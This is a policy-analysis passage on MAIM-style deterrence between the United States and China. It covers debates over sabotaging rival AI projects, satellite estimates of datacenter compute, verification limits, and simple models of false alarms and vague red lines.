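Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND object that threatening to sabotage another country's AI development is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals are only trying to preserve some balance of power. They add that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war.

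The reply is persuasive when nobody disputes A's intentions. If A's government had announced a crash programme to subdue its rivals, it could hardly complain that B was the first to coerce. At step 6, though, the reply assumes that B is right about A's intentions, which is what the two governments disagree about. B sees a bid for power where A sees a research programme. The step A has reached measures how much of the work AI does, so B can't infer from it what A's leaders want. If a sincere belief in the danger is enough to make sabotage self-defence, any sufficiently frightened government can claim self-defence, even if it has bad reasons for its fear.

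The RAND objection also has a problem. A has chosen to go on to step 6, where the table puts the risk to B at 25%, and B had no say in taking that risk. If B may act only once A agrees that the danger point has been reached, A judges its own case. "Unilateral" therefore describes both governments. "Coercive" fits B better, since B threatens harm to change A's behaviour, while A may have no hostile intentions toward B.

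B would also be the first to do damage, since A has only created a risk. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and automating a laboratory is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. Some governments extend the right to attacks that are about to happen, so B's claim to self-defence depends largely on whether the threat is imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja use that word, but the definition of MAIM that Mazarr quotes from the original paper uses the term "preventive sabotage". Strategists usually distinguish prevention, which targets a danger that may develop later, from preemption, which targets an attack that is on its way.

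B's attack at step 6 looks like prevention. If B waited until step 9, it would have a much stronger legal claim to self-defence, but it might have too little time left to stop the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change as security experts grasp the stakes, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Norms may well change, at least for a full recursion, but somebody would still have to apply the new norm to a project at step 6.

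Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger case when they call the threat of sabotage "proportionate and justifiable" against a state bidding for complete power. They can defend MAIM this way without denying that the threat is coercive. But the defence requires B to consider that it might be wrong when it chooses how to sabotage A. If B does turn out to have been wrong, A can recover from a slowed training run much more easily than from a bombed datacenter.

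### Stokes's report on AGI

Jacob Stokes, a CNAS researcher and former national security staffer in the Obama administration, considers the question from the perspective of a possible saboteur. His *Superpowers and AGI*, which the think tank published on 27 August 2026, assumes that artificial general intelligence is imminent or already exists. Stokes defines AGI as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. He makes nine recommendations, including that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants officials to track the inputs to AGI and the key performance thresholds of frontier systems, to open diplomatic channels with China that have AGI on the agenda, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

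Some press coverage misrepresented this as a call for war. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) attributed its headline's advice to Stokes, who actually recommended rehearsing the decision. But Stokes does discuss attacks as options. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins also quotes the remark that datacenters "can be bombed with conventional munitions". According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

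At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, according to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*, an article from the Chinese news site Guancha that China.com republished. The agencies that would help carry out an attack would therefore also help set the standard of proof for it.

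*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants work through an AGI crisis for the United States, with someone playing the National Security Advisor. A similar exercise might help American officials find their own trigger, but China would not know that red line unless Washington published the result. To find out whether Beijing would accept the American judgment, the organisers would also need a Chinese team that was free to place the danger point somewhere else.

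Stokes divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that these phases might blur together if the emergence of AGI is "neither discrete nor observable". Officials can't plan to intervene just before an event that has no clear date, and two competent analysts might disagree by a year about when a state reaches the cusp.

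Stokes also argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state might fail to turn the technology into wealth and power. This weakens the case for treating AGI as the trigger. If the United States fears Chinese dominance, China could reach AGI without posing the danger meant to justify an attack.

Wilkins assumes the "laggard state" is the United States, but the four phases could apply to either country. Guancha notes that Stokes cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI putting the United States months ahead, which makes China the laggard for now. Any argument that the trailing state is entitled to sabotage the leader would therefore favour Beijing first. A Chinese counterpart of Stokes could also cite an official US document. In November 2024, according to *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, the US-China Economic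 and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

### How Beijing regards AGI

To judge whether China was bidding for dominance, the American government would have to form a view of China's aims. Stokes interprets the evidence on Chinese policy in four ways and concludes that the truth is probably a messy mixture of them all. He writes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it isn't the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

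Other specialists are more definite, but they contradict one another. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House of Representatives committee in April that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite. Part of the disagreement is over the AI+ action plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025. The Jamestown analysis finds targets linked to AGI in the plan. According to the introduction to the *PLA Daily* translation, the prevailing expert view is that China is not pursuing AGI and that the plan is an industrial policy for spreading AI through the economy. A government deciding whether China had made a "bid" would have to choose between these readings, and nothing in MAIM would stop it from choosing the more alarming one.

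Some Chinese experts reject the idea that AGI could justify an attack. Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, responding to Stokes in Kankan News's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), said that Americans were treating AGI like a nuclear weapon when it would be the foundation of almost all future technology. Peng compared it to the internet, which people don't call a weapon. Someone who holds this view may think that no step on the ten-step scale makes a laboratory a fair target.

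A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, treats the dangers of AI as serious. Its examples are cyber operations, biological research, autonomous military systems and large-scale disinformation, where trouble that begins in one country can spread to others, but they do not include the automation of AI research. Neither Peng nor the commentary represents the Chinese government's position, but if officials think similarly, Washington and Beijing may be judging danger by different criteria, and agreeing on a numerical threshold would not resolve much of their disagreement.

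### The Chinese reaction to Stokes

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times* who wrote as a private citizen, gave the most detailed answer to Stokes. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, Hu (2026) argued that China should treat an American strike on its datacenters as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and datacenters in the Asia-Pacific, and against targets in the United States. Hu said the aim was deterrence, so that people like Stokes would not dare even to think of such a strike.

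Hu did not accept that fear of AGI was the real motive. He described a circle of American strategists willing to do anything to preserve their country's supremacy, and he warned that Washington might resort to force if economic and political pressure failed to hold China back. A has the same suspicion of B in the example. When a competitor says that a rival's research has become dangerous, it is hard for the rival to tell whether the claim is sincere or a pretext.

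Hu's column contains a much clearer line than Stokes's report, but that line concerns the bombing of datacenters, which is easy to recognise. Neither text is as definite about the level of AI that might lead someone to bomb them.

Stokes also had critics at home. According to the Guancha report, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, said it would be extremely reckless to strike datacenters because of how China might or might not use them in future. He objects to preventive strikes in general, and his objection would apply equally to a Chinese strike on American datacenters.

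### Has any government published a trigger?

Neither the United States nor China appears to have published what would trigger it to sabotage the other's AI projects. Hu observed in September 2026 that officials on both sides avoid discussing such showdowns in public, which is why he felt free to discuss them. Guancha, though hostile to Stokes, noted that a think tank's report is not a US government decision.

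Chinese officials have objected to the idea of a Chinese AI threat. On 14 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about American AI companies that had described China's progress as a danger to the United States. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that AI concerns the common welfare of humanity and that all sides should work to keep it open and inclusive, as China.com reported in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益 应推动开放包容发展* (2026). According to the headline, the ministry also said that spreading stories of an AI threat serves nobody's interests. In August, another spokesman, Lin Jian, was asked about American pressure on other countries to choose between the two powers' AI partnerships. He said that China firmly opposes dividing the world into rival camps over AI, according to Dong and Sun (2026) in *外交部：坚决反对在人工智能问题上搞选边站队*. Neither spokesman indicated what China would do if an American project began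 to look dangerous.

American officials have come closer to MAIM's language without adopting its threat of sabotage. Remler quotes Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, who told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that improper use of AI can "erode deterrence" and "create destabilizing effects". Kratsios was talking about how states use AI, whereas MAIM would have states act against their rivals' development of it. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for government evaluations of the national security risks of leading Chinese models. This is a step towards judging those models, but the plan attaches no penalty to the results.

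In *Red Lines*, Remler asks whether Chinese systems have crossed capability thresholds that endanger American security, but he does not propose a threshold that would trigger an attack. He recommends testing, cybersecurity alerts, regular reports and monthly meetings with allies. He also wants the Department of Commerce to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release. By June 2026 the department had published three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months after release.

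## Can a rival tell whether the line has been crossed?

Foreign governments can observe an AI project's buildings, its power supply and, roughly, its number of chips. The triggers described so far mostly depend on things that are harder to see, such as what a developer uses its chips for, what its models can do, and how much of its research runs without people. In a post on X that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks wrote that an intelligence recursion would probably take months and be "discernible". That is plausible for a huge building project but much less so for a change in how an existing laboratory works.

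### What satellites show at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated the computing power of a Huawei datacenter at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) explain the method in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the cooling equipment on a building indicates how much power the chips inside can use. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images, identified the type, size and number of cooling units, and estimated 286 megawatts for four buildings. They left out the northern part of the campus, where the buildings look nearly identical but have too few cooling towers for modern AI chips.

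Three of the four buildings seemed to be in use. The images showed coloured smears from moving fans and water vapour over at least one cooling tower, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a directory entry for the site, also mentions parked cars. The images could not show how full the racks were, so Epoch AI applied an occupancy rate of about 76% reported for the surrounding district, which gave 170 megawatts. The images could not show the chips either, so Epoch AI inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into use four months after its sale. The resulting estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

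That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Even with such a wide margin of error, the estimate helps an American government that fears a Chinese bid for dominance judge the gap between the two countries. Construction also gives plenty of warning. Workers began clearing the land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building started running 20 months later, in June 2025.

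A rival can learn much less from the images about what the chips are doing. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many users and purposes, and its servers suit both training large models and running finished ones. If Huawei reassigned a building from its customers to thousands of AI researchers, the fans would keep running as before, and a rival would not get a 20-month warning of the change.

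### Sites that are harder to find

Horinger is easy to study because it is so big. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a datacenter with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and its heat and power lines are visible from above. Smaller sites are harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. It reports that Epoch AI had located the buildings holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI searched only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency should do better. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands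 of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

A state could also hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could train a model under the sea, but only in demanding conditions, and that rivals could watch for the ships that lay the power cables. Ordinary industrial buildings would be easier to hide in, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention. The chips would still need about 130 megawatts of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a state might generate that much covertly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers are large enough.

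For now, hidden sites are probably the smaller problem. The leading developers do much of their work at well-known sites, but rivals have difficulty finding out what they do there.

### Unreleased models and other hidden progress

A developer can use a new model in its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it. A foreign government can test a released model as a customer, but it needs a spy, a leak or the developer's own account to learn about an unreleased one.

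The developer's account may come late. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling sharply in February 2026, but OpenAI did not publish the record until November. A rival relying on broad capability tests, which do not show the sudden change, could have missed it for those nine months. Similarly, outsiders know how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes because Anthropic chose to tell them.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are fairly optimistic about such disclosure. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, they expect breakthroughs to remain public because private companies lead the field and profit from publicity. But a company that expected sabotage once its research became fully autonomous would have good reason not to announce that it had reached that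 point. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that a state might even spread false information to make itself look less advanced.

Even a spy inside the laboratory might not be able to tell whether the line has been crossed. Abecassis of MIRI points out that developers themselves struggle with capability thresholds because progress is broad, abilities are hard to predict, and models can improve after training. These problems are worse for a government watching from abroad.

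A rival that correctly learned the purpose of a training run would still know little about what the resulting model could do. If the developers could not forecast the model's abilities, spying on them would not give the rival a forecast either.

Models can improve after their initial training, so a rival's accurate test result from March might be badly out of date by June, even if the developer had put up no new building and started no large training run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes this as an important uncertainty for any system based on sabotage. A large pretraining run would be fairly easy to disrupt, but rivals might get no early warning if a little further training could make an existing model dangerous.

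Governments can also misjudge the gap between rivals by comparing hardware, because an AI programme whose datacenter has 7% of a rival's computing power does not necessarily have 7% of the rival's abilities. Arnold argues that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much as chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, having spent much less on it than American developers spent on their leading models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

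Hendrycks and colleagues also propose watching the professional activities of AI developers' scientists. This may be the best evidence of a recursion available to an outsider, because a well-placed employee could probably tell whether people still chose the experiments. It would be less useful against salami slicing, because no employee would see a sudden change.

### False alarms and missed crossings

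Arnold gives two examples of mistakes a government could make with such evidence. It might see a rival stockpiling advanced chips and infer a race to superintelligence, when the rival was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a powerful new model design.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how common the first mistake could be. Suppose that intelligence agencies carry out 1,000 reviews of foreign AI projects, and that in 50 of them the project really is over the line. The agencies flag 90% of these, or 45, and miss 5. They also wrongly flag 10% of the other 950, or 95. The share of alarms that are right is

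45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

About two in three alarms are therefore false, even though the agencies judge nine in ten projects correctly, because harmless projects far outnumber dangerous ones. If only 5 of the 1,000 projects were over the line, fewer than one alarm in twenty would be right.

The agencies could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Suppose they then flag 70% of real crossings and 2% of other cases. They would raise far fewer false alarms but miss three times as many real crossings.

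A vaguer line makes both missed crossings and false alarms more common. An analyst looking for "destabilizing" projects can misjudge both the project and what the government means by the word. Suppose these two errors are independent, equally large and normally distributed, and the projects lie equally far from the line on either side. The combined error is then √2, or about 1.4, times as large as the error about the project alone. The agencies would now flag only about 82% of the real crossings and wrongly flag about 18% of the other projects.

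| Case | Real crossings flagged | Real crossings missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| Stronger evidence required | 35 | 15 | 19 | 65% |
| Vaguer line | 41 | 9 | 171 | 19% |

A second review of every flagged project would help a lot if it were independent of the first. At the original error rates, 81% of the alarms that both reviews confirmed would be correct. But another review takes time, and two teams that study the same cooling towers may well make the same mistake.

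A government could avoid the extra errors by giving its own analysts a precise trigger and being vague only towards its rival. Its officials would then have to agree on that trigger in private, which is hard for the same reasons as agreeing on one in public.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that stays behind the line may suffer sabotage anyway. Let h be the chance of sabotage for a state that crosses the line and f the chance for a state that does not. Let V be the value of crossing and S the cost of being sabotaged, which for simplicity is the same in both cases. Staying behind the line is the better choice only if

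(h − f)S > V

If V = 20, S = 30 and every alarm leads to sabotage, the state holds back in the original example, where h − f is 0.8 and the left side is 24. With the vaguer line, h − f is 0.64 and the left side is 19.2, which is less than V, so the state does slightly better by crossing, although it does badly either way.

### Can threats win transparency?

Inspecting rivals more closely would reduce these errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. In a passage that MIRI quotes, they write that the threat gives states "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals, such as inspection". Abecassis objects that this is circular, because the threat works only if the state making it can tell when its rival crosses the line. A state that needs inspections to tell cannot use the threat to obtain them.

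Suppose State B demands that State A admit inspectors and threatens sabotage if A's research becomes fully autonomous. A can refuse the inspectors and continue its research, expecting that B will not know when the research reaches that point.

Abecassis suggests that B could escape the circle by threatening things it can already see, such as ordinary datacenters or targets unrelated to AI. B would then be punishing A for refusing inspection, whether or not A had done anything dangerous. Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented and says states have reason to resist such blackmail. B would also have to check very carefully anything A disclosed under that pressure.

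Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with what states can do on their own and "mature into a system of international verification". Intelligence agencies already spy on their rivals' technology and need little encouragement to spy on AI. On this account, espionage supports a rough threat at first, the threat leads to some transparency, and better information then lets states enforce more exact lines.

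This reply breaks the circle when espionage is good enough to support the first threat. B doesn't need inspectors to notice a crash programme in a new datacenter the size of Colossus 2, and a source inside the laboratory might reveal a recursion. The reply is weaker for triggers based on capability or risk, because even A's developers may not know what their next model will be able to do.

Whether a rival can tell also depends on timing. The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay agreed that limited visibility makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter thought this was not yet a problem, because security was so poor and there were so few frontier datacenters to watch, but that states would eventually have to deal with it. Koopmanschap and Barten find that detecting hidden sites becomes intractable as the computing power needed for a dangerous project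 falls. States would therefore have to set up verification while espionage still worked reasonably well, when they may see little urgency in negotiating it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they say this is a problem with advanced AI in general, not MAIM in particular. They are right that rivals would spy on and fear each other without MAIM. But a government that had adopted MAIM would also have promised to act on those fears, even though most of them could be false alarms.

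### Keeping thieves out and letting rivals in

If espionage is to come first, rivals must still be able to spy on AI companies. Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, argue that security at the main AI projects must therefore be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival states to see the work and sabotage it. Rivals would also have to detect and stop a dangerous project within its "breakout time", the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI.

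It is unclear whether any level of security meets the requirement. Some defences would stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence service, because states have more money and patience and can recruit employees. But any group that finds a software flaw can use it, so a company cannot leave one open only to Chinese intelligence. AI that hacks expertly would also give small groups some abilities that only states have had.

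Arnold points out that access for monitoring is hard to separate from access for theft. A spy who can read an unreleased model's test results may also be able to copy the model, and a company that discovers the break-in has no reason to assume the spy was only monitoring. The company would probably respond by improving its security, which would leave the rival government with less information and make its next judgment less reliable.

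Karl Mueller, in the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, observes that a state cannot maximise both its protection against attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. He adds that it would be difficult to make American AI vulnerable enough to reassure them, because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts, and is mostly privately owned. Companies would have to leave their most valuable property exposed for the sake of relations between governments.

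Agreed inspections would let the companies fix their flaws, but they would also reveal sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart that an inspector would have to see commercial secrets and possibly military weaknesses. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant, by contrast, learn little about the host country's conventional forces.

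One side could probably also see more than the other. Arnold thinks Chinese agencies have the easier task, because American laboratories have been lax about security and an open society is easier to spy on. Leading Chinese companies have released many of their models openly, which helps Washington judge those models but not the ones they keep private. If Arnold is right, the United States would know less about China's unreleased models than China knew about American ones, and would be more likely both to miss a real crossing and to think one had happened when it had not.

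## Can an unclear line make states more cautious?

A state that does not know exactly where its rival's line is may stay well back from it. MIRI's framework for deterrence largely excludes this possibility, since it starts from a red line that the deterrer has clearly communicated. Hendrycks and Khoja call it "categorically false" that deterrence requires a state to set out highly precise lines beforehand. They cite examples from law and cyberwarfare, but the best argument for deliberate uncertainty comes from the Cold War.

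### A threat that leaves something to chance

American leaders in the 1950s struggled to make some of their nuclear threats believable because carrying them out would have been suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) suggested that a government could instead threaten to do something that might lead to war through a false alarm, an accident, panic or a misunderstanding. An adversary can believe this threat because it does not depend on the government choosing to start a war.

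Schelling compares this to two people in a boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat, the other has good reason to row, because the boat may now tip over even if neither of them wants it to.

Schelling saw American troops in Europe as a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the probability of war rose as Soviet forces moved from one to the next. Many people pictured the troops as a single trip wire that would set off a full-scale war if Soviet forces touched it. Schelling also thought of the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper and riskier further down, rather than a cliff edge where someone could stand safely and decide whether to jump.

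This is a good answer to salami slicing. If a government announces that it will sabotage only a full recursion, its rival can take every smaller step for free. Suppose instead that each of ten steps towards full automation carries a 5% chance of provoking sabotage. The chance of provoking it at some point along the way is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

and the rival has some reason to hesitate at every step, however small.

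Uncertainty also makes mistakes less dangerous. If a government has promised certain sabotage and its rival presses on, the government must carry out the sabotage or lose credibility, even if the rival's leaders just failed to stop one of their own companies in time. Schelling had a similar worry about enemies who could not control their allies or commanders. He writes that if the threat is a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the enemy goes ahead anyway, the odds are still nineteen to one that no such war will follow.

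Schelling warned, however, against trying to keep an enemy guessing about a decision that remains entirely one's own. The enemy may work out that a government free to choose would rather not fight, especially over an advance made "in moderate bites", and the vague threat then looks like a bluff. This is awkward for MAIM because a government that has chosen a trigger and kept it secret can always let one more small step pass, and its rival knows that.

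The case for ambiguity is stronger if governments themselves do not know what they would do. Schelling points out that even an orderly government with fairly cool-headed leaders makes decisions imperfectly, particularly in a crisis. Its choice may depend on who is in the room, which studies officials have finished, and how someone with delegated authority reads the situation. If American officials learned tomorrow that Chinese AIs were designing their own successors, neither Beijing nor Washington could predict with much confidence how the United States would react. Because this uncertainty is real, it may restrain a rival more than a secret threshold in a planning document would.

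But the rival has to see the risk. Schelling says a government cannot just announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that makes everyone a little less sure they can keep the situation under control. Under MAIM, this might mean an intrusion into a datacenter that the target is meant to notice, which would add caution but also create some real danger.

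AI research also differs from the invasions Schelling mostly had in mind because it is already going on. Schelling separates threats that keep an adversary from starting something from threats that make an adversary stop, which are harder because the threatening side usually has to act first. If the line is a recognisable future step, such as a recursion, the rival only has to avoid that step. But a laboratory that cannot tell whether its present work is already over the line would have to stop or even undo that work to be safe.

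### The comparison with law

Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as shaping how others perceive risk, and they say MAIM does this through precise red lines, strategic ambiguity and continuing communication. Their example of useful ambiguity is the word "reasonable", which lawmakers deliberately leave without an exact definition but which still affects how people behave.

A vague line could cover dangers that an exact one would miss, because nobody can list in advance every dangerous thing an AI laboratory might try. Similarly, many drivers go exactly as fast as the speed limit allows, but a duty to drive with reasonable care obliges them to slow down in fog even without a sign requiring it.

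An unclear line could also make use of developers' knowledge, since they usually know better than a foreign government which of their experiments are dangerous. If a rival threatens to sabotage any project that poses an unreasonable danger, developers have reason to be most careful with the experiments that worry them most. A fixed limit on automation would treat careful and reckless laboratories alike. The benefit of an unclear line depends on the rival being able to tell careful laboratories from reckless ones, because care that outsiders can't observe won't protect a laboratory from sabotage.

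Hendrycks and Khoja add that tax law is one of the few areas of law without such standards, and that it is particularly fragile. They overstate the absence of standards, since American tax law lets businesses deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses. But a precise line might encourage AI developers to act as tax planners do, arranging their research to stay just within the letter of the rule.

The legal standard "reasonable" works partly because judges have spent generations deciding what it covers. A company unsure whether its conduct is reasonable can read past cases or ask a lawyer. No such record exists for AI projects that frighten foreign governments. Hendrycks and Khoja instead propose detailed, continuing dialogue, in which states start with ambiguous lines and gradually explain how they would respond to particular developments. On this view, ambiguity is useful at the start but should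 decrease as the dialogue continues.

Even so, Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as too vague a threshold. "Reasonable" has no exact definition either, but it probably works better because people agree about the extreme cases of unreasonable behaviour and argue only about those in between. Nearly everyone thinks it unreasonable to drive drunk at twice the speed limit, for example. But two informed people can look at the same model and disagree about whether AGI has already arrived or is still decades away. "Intelligence recursion" has clearer extreme cases. A laboratory where people do all the research is clearly below the line, and one where a fleet of AIs designs the next generation alone is clearly above it, even if people disagree about the laboratories in between.

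### Does the cyber example hold up?

Hendrycks and Khoja's main evidence from world politics is that American generals have indicated that the United States would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody outside the government knows how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

The written policy is even less exact. The US Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* said the country would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on civilians or infrastructure, or on nuclear forces and the systems that control them and warn of attack. The passage does not name cyberattacks, and its list of examples is explicitly incomplete. The department added that it would keep "some ambiguity"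 about what might lead to a nuclear response.

Experts disagreed about whether this moved the line. Robert Soofer and Greg Weaver, two of the review's main authors, told reporters that the language did not differ from the Obama administration's and only gave more examples, according to Defense News' *Yes a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018). An analysis published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, concluded instead that two added sentences had dramatically changed what counted as "extreme". Officials in Beijing and Moscow presumably found the passage no easier to interpret. Still, nobody attacked the grid, which is a point in favour of Hendrycks and Khoja.

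American policy has stayed vague since then. The Biden administration finished the last formal review in 2022 and kept the phrase about extreme circumstances. In 2026 the Defense Department chose a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Elbridge Colby, who leads it, reportedly wants more "credible" options for using smaller nuclear weapons in a regional war. Like Schelling, he wants a threat that an enemy would find more believable than all-out war, but he would rely on smaller weapons rather than on chance.

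Nuclear-armed states have shown restraint at the nuclear level while constantly intruding on each other at lower levels of conflict. In the 2018 review, the department said Russia, China and North Korea were becoming more aggressive in cyberspace, and conceded that nuclear forces "cannot prevent all conflict or provocations". In February 2024, American security agencies announced that the Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport operators, apparently to prepare to disrupt them in a future conflict. The United States is also active below the nuclear level. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, reported that officials had previewed a plan that emphasized offensive operations.

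A vague line in AI might likewise prevent an open bid for dominance but do little about anything milder. That would be less reassuring than it is in cyberspace, where small intrusions into a power company don't lead to a blackout unless somebody decides to cause one. Many small steps in automating research may add up to an intelligence recursion without any such decision.

States also have much less to gain from blacking out American cities in peacetime than from better AI. Suppose a blackout is worth 5 units to the attacker, which would lose 10,000 from nuclear retaliation. Any chance of retaliation above one in 2,000 is enough to deter the attack, so the line can be extremely vague. Now suppose that continuing AI research is worth an extra 40 units and that sabotage would mean a loss of 60. The state prefers to stop only if the chance of sabotage is above two in three. Nobody can be sure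 that the nuclear threat is what protects the grid, since ordinary military retaliation might be enough.

Wildeford and Delaney use the 2018 review to argue against MAIM. China might risk a nuclear response if it disabled an American AI project with a cyberattack, and a missile attack on a datacenter would probably be riskier. China's leaders might prefer to accept the risk of American dominance. The ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja admire would then deter sabotage, and American developers who expected this would have less reason to be careful.

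### How much vagueness is too much?

A simple model with invented numbers helps to explain why a little vagueness can work when a lot of it fails. Suppose State A can take its AI programme to any level x from 0 to 100, and gains x from getting there. State B will sabotage the programme once it passes a certain trigger. Sabotage costs A 60 in damage and delay, but A can rebuild and carry on. If A plans to go to level x, it can expect

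x − 60 × (chance that the trigger lies below x)

If A knows that the trigger is at 60, it can stop there and keep 60. Racing on to 100 would bring only 100 − 60 = 40, so A stops.

Now suppose B is vague about its trigger, and A thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 70. Each level beyond 50 is worth 1 to A but raises the chance of sabotage by five percentage points, an expected loss of 3. A therefore stops at 50, so B's vagueness has made it ten levels more cautious.

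If the trigger could be anywhere from 35 to 85, A has to stop at 35 to be safe. Racing to 100 still gives A a payoff of 40 even if it is sabotaged, so A does better to race than to stop.

| Where A thinks the trigger may lie | A's payoff from stopping at the safe edge | A's payoff from racing to 100 | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60 | 60 | 40 | Stops at 60 |
| 50 to 70 | 50 | 40 | Stops at 50 |
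| 41 to 79 | 41 | 40 | Stops at 41 |
| 35 to 85 | 35 | 40 | Races to 100 |

If w is how far the trigger might lie on either side of 60, A stops only when

60 − w > 40

so deterrence breaks down at w = 20.

Vagueness makes stopping less attractive, because A has to stop earlier to be safe, but it doesn't change what A gets from racing. A state that goes all the way to 100 already expects sabotage, and in the model the timing of the sabotage doesn't matter. A little vagueness therefore makes A hold back, but too much leaves it with so little to protect that it no longer tries to avoid sabotage. The change is sudden, with A stopping at 41 when w is 19 and going to 100 when w is 21. More timid leaders would make the same choice, because A is certain to be safe at 35 and certain to be sabotaged on the way to 100, so neither option is a gamble.

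Uncertainty about the law can have the same two effects. People who are slightly unsure what the law requires may take extra care, while people who have little idea how to comply have less reason to try.

B could also make A stop at 50 by announcing a precise trigger at 50. A vague trigger has an advantage over this only if B is unwilling to act that early. If the trigger is somewhere between 50 and 70, A behaves as if it were at 50, while B has to be ready to act only at 60 on average. If B announced 50 but did not mean to act before 60, A could expose the bluff by going to 55.

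The model leaves out false alarms, which would lead A to race at lower levels of vagueness.

The outcome also depends heavily on A's ability to recover. Suppose A lost 60 when sabotaged and its programme also ended at the level it had reached. With a trigger between 35 and 85, A would on average reach 60 and lose 60 if it raced, ending with nothing, so it would stop at 35 after all. A government that can reliably end a rival's project can therefore be much vaguer about its trigger than one that can only delay the project.

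### When stopping costs as much as sabotage

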